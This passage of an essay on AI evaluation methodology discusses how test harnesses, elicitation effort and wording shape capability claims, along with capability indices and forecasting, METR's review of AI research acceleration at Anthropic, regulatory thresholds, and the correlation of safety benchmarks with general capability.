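Leaving out the harness can also make progress look larger than it is. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared the 99.9% OpenAI announced with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92.

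Several small losses in performance can compound into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each reduce performance to 95% of what it would otherwise be, the result is 0.95⁹, or 63%. If each reduces it to 90%, the result is 39%. This assumes that the settings act independently, but in practice a good choice in one may compensate for a bad choice in another. They also trace a hypothetical fall from 80.8% to 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but six of the nine steps are estimates, and the three measured steps also involve a change of model. The example illustrates how losses multiply but doesn't measure the typical loss.

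### Why a failure shows less than a success

A model can do a task if its success rate is high in at least one permitted set-up, so one good result is enough to show that it can. It can't do the task only if its success rate is low in every permitted set-up, including those nobody has tried. Chance aside, any single score is therefore a lower limit on the best score the model could achieve. Astra's 62.7% was compatible with its score of 99.9% in another harness, and that higher score rules out the claim that Astra can't learn these games.

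A failed test is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the evidence is stronger when the test was more likely to reveal that ability. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task, and the model then fails a test that no incapable model would pass. If a capable model would pass 90% of the time, the failure lowers the reader's estimate to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 9%. If a poor set-up means a capable model would pass only 30% of the time, the estimate falls only to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5), or 41%. Reports of failure should therefore describe how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. After many good attempts with different tools and prompts, a reader can reasonably conclude that the model probably can't do the task.

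Passing a test proves ability only if the model did so without cheating or luck. Suppose 90% of capable models pass a test, and leaked answers would let an incapable model pass 30% of the time. A reader who thought a model had a 50% chance of being capable would raise that estimate only to 75% after it passed. The set-up must also leave the work to the model. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs, and treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

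Even a genuine success proves only that a system can do the tested task. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most real-world situations. The difference between what success and failure prove gives writers a reason to avoid "cannot", but it doesn't justify saying that a system can do other tasks. Claims about other tasks need evidence such as correlations and held-out predictions.

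### A remedy that asks for narrower wording

Much of this evidence weakens the objection to task-bound wording, because many underclaims are broad statements. "Language models fail at clinical diagnosis", for example, is a negative claim about general capability. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine such a claim being based on a study that tested only GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. Task-bound wording would include those details, and a journalist who kept them could not honestly write the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The 2020 papers that cited Jia and Liang would have been accurate if they had named the systems from 2017.

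These critics mostly propose making reports more specific. Bowman wants anyone who describes a failure to say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current models, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist. They consider three items essential: the exact model version, the level of capability the paper is meant to represent (such as the best available models or cheaper ones in everyday use), and whether reasoning was turned on. They estimate that reporting these three would take about two sentences.

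However, Bowman's request to compare the model that failed with the best current ones goes beyond task-bound wording. A statement such as "GPT-4o mini answered 40% of the questions correctly" can be accurate, yet a doctor who doesn't know the model may take it as typical of AI. To correct that impression, the writer has to say that stronger models exist, which requires evidence about general capability from outside the test. Gringras and Salahshoor relied on such evidence when they used the ECI to measure how far behind each model was.

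A good report of a failure would therefore give the narrow result and then how the model compares with others. It could say that GPT-4o mini answered 40% of the questions correctly without tools, that much more capable models were available, and that the researchers didn't test them. This wording gives readers a reason not to treat the failure as a limit of AI, without claiming that a better model would succeed.

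### What readers infer

The audit covers what papers say, and its researchers note that they didn't measure how anyone interprets the papers. Experiments with readers provide some evidence, but they address claim B only indirectly.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize from a single answer. Participants learned whether a person or a language model had answered one question correctly, then judged whether the same person or model would get another right. The researchers collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks. People generalized in consistent ways that a statistical model could learn to predict.

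People drew conclusions about other questions even from a single answer to a single question, so readers will probably generalize from a result even if the writer describes only the test. This partly supports the objection, because researchers who have scores from many models can estimate how far a result extends, while most readers have to guess by analogy with people. Those guesses are unreliable because models' abilities are so uneven.

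Those guesses can be too generous. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people's expectations didn't match what the models could do. People who see a model give good answers can come to trust it on related questions that it gets wrong. The models in the study are now old, so its results don't show how often current models would fall short of people's expectations, though the way people generalize from a model's answers may have changed less than the models have.

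Other results from the same study support claim B. MIT News reported that participants were more likely to revise their beliefs about a model after a wrong answer than after a right one. If readers of benchmark reports react the same way, a published failure will affect their opinion of a system more than a published success. This reaction may be reasonable, because a wrong answer is more surprising to people who expect a right one and should change their minds more.

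The wording of a result also affects how broadly readers apply it. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, examined 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89% included at least one generic statement. An example is "Introverts and extraverts require different learning environments", which mentions no particular sample or exceptions. In three experiments with 1,578 participants, readers judged findings in generic wording more important and more widely applicable than findings in qualified wording.

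If this holds for AI research, the sentence "language models fail at diagnosis" will seem to apply more widely than a sentence about one model and one test. Narrow wording should then reduce the underclaiming that Bowman describes, at least when the result is a failure. But it could also make readers undervalue a success. If they learn only that a model passed one programming test, they may expect too little of it on other programming tasks, even where results on many tests support expecting more.

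These experiments don't test claim B directly. Vafa and colleagues didn't vary the wording of benchmark reports, and DeJesus and colleagues measured how widely readers thought a finding applied, but not whether they were right. A direct test would show different readers the same benchmark result in task-bound wording, in class-wide wording, or in task-bound wording followed by the model's general standing, then ask them to predict how the model performs on other tasks for which scores are already known. The results would support claim B if predictions after task-bound wording alone were too low on average, and more accurate when the report added the model's standing. If those predictions were too high, readers would still be overestimating the model despite the task-bound wording.

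## Forecasting and safety decisions

One argument for making claims about general capability is that forecasts and safety decisions need them. A forecaster wants to know how AI systems will perform in two years on tests that nobody has written yet. A company releasing a model has to make safety decisions before anyone has tested every dangerous use of it. Both need to know more than the score on one test, but they may not need a single number for general capability.

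### A scale that outlasts single benchmarks

A benchmark can only distinguish between models whose abilities fall within its range. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. Models now go from the bottom of a benchmark's range to the top within a year or two, which leaves too little data for a long trend. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, nobody can forecast benchmark scores for 2035 because tests hard enough for that year's systems don't exist.

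The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links old and new benchmarks through models tested on both. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 or 15 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

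The trend has been a good forecast so far. Epoch AI estimated the rate of 15 points a year from data that ended in December 2025. The best model it listed, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025 and scored 154. At that rate, the best score would be about 166 in early September 2026. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, released that month, a score of 167.

Later values are harder to compare because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, gives GPT-4 a score of 122, while an earlier edition of the index gave it about 126. The same chart put the leading model at 174 in November 2026. That is a seven-point rise between editions and looks like half a year's progress in two months, but it may be partly due to the refit.

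Ho and colleagues used the method to forecast further ahead. On their scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). If that trend continues, the best models will reach about 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks), but their formula gives about 11 weeks for a capability of 4.4 and 17 for 4.5, if a week has 168 hours. A small error in capability therefore becomes a large error in the time horizon.

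A joined scale also needs a supply of harder tests. METR built its time horizon from three sets of tasks, and the easiest tasks take people a few seconds. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest ones, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact.

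### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have tended to expect too little progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with a strong record of predicting world events. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert in its surveys is substantially underestimating progress.

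People known for expecting rapid progress have also underestimated it. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. According to Globaia, three months earlier the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had given a pace that fast less than a 4% chance.

These errors are consistent with claim C, but they don't show that task-bound wording was the cause, because the experts had access to general indices as well as individual scores. Having a single scale didn't prevent the error either. Ho and colleagues calculated that extending their trend line in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models then sped it up. They chose that date as the worst case for their method.

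Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated what people would achieve with AI. In the 2025 laboratory trial, far fewer novices completed the biology tasks than experts and skilled forecasters had expected, both with and without language models. Forecasters who raise their predictions of benchmark scores to correct for past underestimates therefore shouldn't make the same adjustment to their predictions of real-world effects.

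### A scale without equal intervals

Forecasting the pace of AI progress from a capability scale assumes that a point represents the same gain anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). He accepts that a model with higher scores is probably more capable, but argues that no existing measure can show how much more.

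Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, meaning its intervals are equal, because each degree takes the same amount of heat to add for a given quantity of an ideal gas. The ECI's intervals come from the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses to turn scores into capabilities. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as much as one from 50% to 73%. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about equally well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The scores alone therefore don't determine the spacing.

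METR measures time horizons in minutes, but Lewis doubts that minutes are units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, the 426-minute step between them would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight doublings from one minute to 293. METR's data don't determine which description is correct.

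Lewis offers another explanation for the acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models appeared that year, but so did many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. When he reran Epoch AI's analysis, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the new tests happened to favour what the new models did best, the index would have risen faster even if progress had been steady. He thinks METR's measure may have the same problem, because it combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that probably separate models more sharply.

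Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures it tested: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth, a single benchmark called WeirdML, showed none. This fits Lewis's account, since WeirdML doesn't combine benchmarks of different kinds, but one exception out of four is weak evidence. Lewis calls his case far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if the new benchmarks were sharper and progress had really sped up.

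The order of models alone can't establish an acceleration. The ECI rates are 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. Stretching the lower part of the scale so that each old point counts as 1.9 new ones would keep every model's rank but straighten the line and so remove the acceleration.

Several useful forecasts survive this objection:

- Predictions of order survive, such as that next year's best model will beat this year's on most benchmarks.
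- So do dates for reaching a named level. If a forecast says that models will match a certain reference model by June, stretching the scale moves both the forecast and the reference model, and the date stays the same.
- Predictions of a specific result don't need a scale of capability at all. Examples are a score on a named test, or success in an attack on a simulated network.
- Comparisons of speed survive if two groups of models cross the same range. If one developer takes 20 months to get from 140 to 150 and another takes nine, the second is faster on any scale that keeps the order.

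Claims that one model is twice as capable as another, or that progress in general has doubled, are sound only as claims about the index.

Lewis's argument is weaker as an objection to extending a trend line. Different scales lead to different predictions, but forecasters can check which ones come true. Epoch AI chose between its candidate curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit, and two straight lines with a break between them did best on the three measures that showed acceleration. A scale on which progress has been regular is useful for forecasting even if its units are a convention. But the regularity may depend on benchmark makers continuing to produce the same kind of test.

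### Measuring acceleration inside a company

Anthropic has used such an index in its safety assessments. An online summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains the check for acceleration reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic computed its own version of the ECI, now known as the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It then fitted two straight lines to the scores over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

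The ratio matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross this threshold. By the time of the Haiku 5.5 card, the reported ratio was 1.7.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* appeared on 5 November 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the card's mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

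Lewis's objection applies directly to the 1.9 ratio, because the newer models score in a part of the scale that earlier models never reached. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Globaia notes that the ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. That lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has been catching up, or it may be too low if the other developers had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks.

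METR based its overall judgement on the index, interviews, research records and data on computing power. It estimated that the pace on well-specified tasks was about twice the earlier one, and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. These sources together are better evidence than the index alone, though much of the evidence came from one company's own staff.

The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration, which no capability index can measure. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If we apply that share to a doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone would multiply the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly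 how much AI was speeding up the research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

Even an index with a wide margin of error can be more informative than employees' impressions, as it was for Anthropic's risk assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. METR later said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

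### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose a developer suspects that a model has a dangerous ability nobody has tested. Let p be the probability that it does. If the developer says nothing and the ability exists, the loss is L1. If the developer gives a warning and the ability doesn't exist, the loss is L2, which might consist of delays, wasted security work and restrictions on honest users. Staying silent has an expected cost of pL1, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)L2. The warning is worth giving when

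pL1 > (1 − p)L2, or p > L2 / (L1 + L2).

If missing the ability is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should warn about the ability when its probability is above 1/10, even if it probably isn't there.

In the earlier example, a model that failed a thorough test still had a 9% chance of having the ability, just under this threshold. With poor elicitation, the chance was 41%, which is far enough above the threshold that a warning would clearly be justified.

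Weak evidence can also change the decision in the other direction. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on artificial data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. Suppose it catches 90% of real accelerations and a regulator initially puts the probability of an acceleration at 5%. After an alarm, the probability is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.361), or 11%. That is too low for a scientist to announce an acceleration, but high enough to cross a threshold of 10%. A sensible response would be to look more closely, as Ho and colleagues recommend.

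The formula assumes that a warning prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the condition becomes p > L2 / (L1/2 + L2), and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. If every warning had exactly a 10% chance of being right, about nine in ten would be wrong, and people might stop listening.

Broad claims about capability are not always the safer choice when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. For a hospital, letting a bad model check prescriptions without supervision may do nine times as much harm as failing to use a good one. The hospital should then wait until it is more than 90% likely that the model can do the work. A 50% probability is enough to justify a warning about a dangerous ability, but too low to justify relying on a useful one.

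### Who should weigh the costs

Philosophers of science debated in the 1950s whether scientists could leave it to others to weigh the consequences of mistakes. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

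Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Other people can then weigh these probabilities against how bad each mistake would be for them. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions. Someone choosing a vaccine for children needs more confidence that it is free of live virus than someone choosing one for animals, so there is no single level of confidence at which a scientist should accept that a vaccine is safe in this respect.

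Jeffrey's view would allow a tester to report a narrow benchmark result alongside a prediction. For example, a tester could write that a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and then give a 15% probability that it could take over a defended company network. The prediction goes beyond the task-bound result to make a claim about general capability, but its uncertainty is explicit. Readers would still make their own decisions, so the hospital and the regulator could use the same report.

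Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who states a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. Jeffrey denied this because being 15% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence. Whoever is right, testers make value judgments before anyone calculates a probability. They choose which dangers to look for, how much effort to put into elicitation and when to stop. If a model is still improving when the test budget runs out, as Mythos Preview was, whether to continue depends partly on how much harm a missed ability could do.

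METR's report on Anthropic comes close to what Jeffrey wanted, since it gives a central estimate and a range and separates measurements from judgements. However, readers can't easily revise the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Infobae gives the range in its article, but its headline, that Anthropic's models are advancing at twice the previous speed, omits both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. A regulator with time to read the report can use a probability as Jeffrey intended, but many other readers will see only the central estimate.

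### Rules about generality and rules about one hazard

Some safety rules apply to a model because it is general or advanced, and others because of a specific capability it may have.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the evidence must support |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Competence at a wide range of distinct tasks | Breadth |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Rank among models |
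| OpenAI, Critical level in cybersecurity | Attacks on well-defended systems without human help | Success at one kind of task, including untested targets |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | Serious help with known (CB-1) or novel (CB-2) chemical or biological weapons | Success at one kind of task, including untested weapons |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Dramatic acceleration caused by AI | A rate of progress and its cause |

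The EU AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality". The European Commission's 2025 guidance gives a test that is easier to check. A model normally counts if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it. The guidance excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, regardless of the computing power used to train them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk, though its developer can argue otherwise.

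Computing power is a convenient measure because developers know it before they test a model, but it is a poor substitute for capability over longer periods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 3 × 10²³ two years later, well below the limit. Their estimate is very uncertain, and results for different model families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall. Still, a growing number of capable models will probably fall below a fixed limit unless the Commission changes it, as the Act allows.

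The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the most advanced ones. This only requires ranking the models, so the definition works even if equal differences in score don't represent equal differences in capability. A general index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is well suited to that comparison, but a regulator can't tell from a model's rank which dangers to guard against.

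Some safety thresholds cover a single hazard and are defined by what a model can do. OpenAI reserves its Critical level in cybersecurity for models that can, for example, find flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. In August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and in September it named Astra its first model to do so. One argument for acting when a danger can't be ruled out is that missing it would do more harm than a false alarm. Anthropic likewise treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

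Applying these rules still requires conclusions that go beyond the test results. No one can test a model on every well-defended system, and no one should build a novel weapon to find out whether a model can help. The AI Security Institute declined to draw conclusions about well-defended networks from Mythos Preview's success on undefended ones, but a company applying the Critical threshold has to reach some conclusion about them. That inference still goes less far beyond the evidence than one about general capability, and specialists can identify the missing evidence that would narrow the gap.

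A hazard threshold can also lead to a more precise response. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes these safeguards for Mythos 5.1. A rule based only on overall capability would have to treat both forms alike, because they share the same underlying model.

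Companies still use overall capability as a shortcut when they judge risk. In its assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic begins its argument about alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) by noting that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 similarly says that the model doesn't advance the company's capability frontier. The shortcut saves effort and is a reasonable first step, since a weaker model will usually be weaker at dangerous tasks too.

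A measure of general capability can't replace tests of each hazard. Suppose scores on every task correlate at 0.9 with general capability, and one model is half a standard deviation below another overall. If the remaining variation in each task's scores is independent and normally distributed, the weaker model has a 23% chance of beating the stronger one on any given task. Across ten such tasks, it has a 93% chance of scoring higher on at least one. Anthropic tests its models separately for biological and other risks, and this calculation suggests that it needs to keep doing so even for models less capable than its best.

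### Separating safety from general capability

Safety researchers can also use general capability scores to check whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed this check in *Safetywashing*. They computed capability scores for dozens of models, using the first principal component of the models' results on ordinary benchmarks, and correlated those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks.

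Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability, including ETHICS, which asks for moral judgements, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could therefore report a higher score on such a test as progress in safety when it had only built a more capable model. The paper calls this safetywashing. Other tests, including several for social bias, correlated only weakly with capability. More capable models got worse safety scores on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they had more of that knowledge.

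Task-bound wording such as "The model scored 80% on TruthfulQA" is accurate, but it omits the score to expect from the model's general capability. Readers need that expected score to judge whether safety research is working. Subtracting it from the actual score would show how much the developer has achieved beyond it. This check relies on how models rank, so Lewis's objection does little to weaken it.

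A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation is only a reason against crediting the improvement to safety work, or funding special research into a problem that general progress is already solving. It also comes from a particular set of models and may change with new training methods.

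Some later results show capability and safety moving in opposite directions. In the 2026 experiments on long mathematical reasoning, training that improved models' scores in science and programming also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 describes it as the most capable Sonnet model so far, with an alignment risk that is very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Neither case repeats the 2024 analysis, since that would require safety and capability scores for many current models. But they give regulators a reason to ask for both kinds of score, since one can fall while the other rises.
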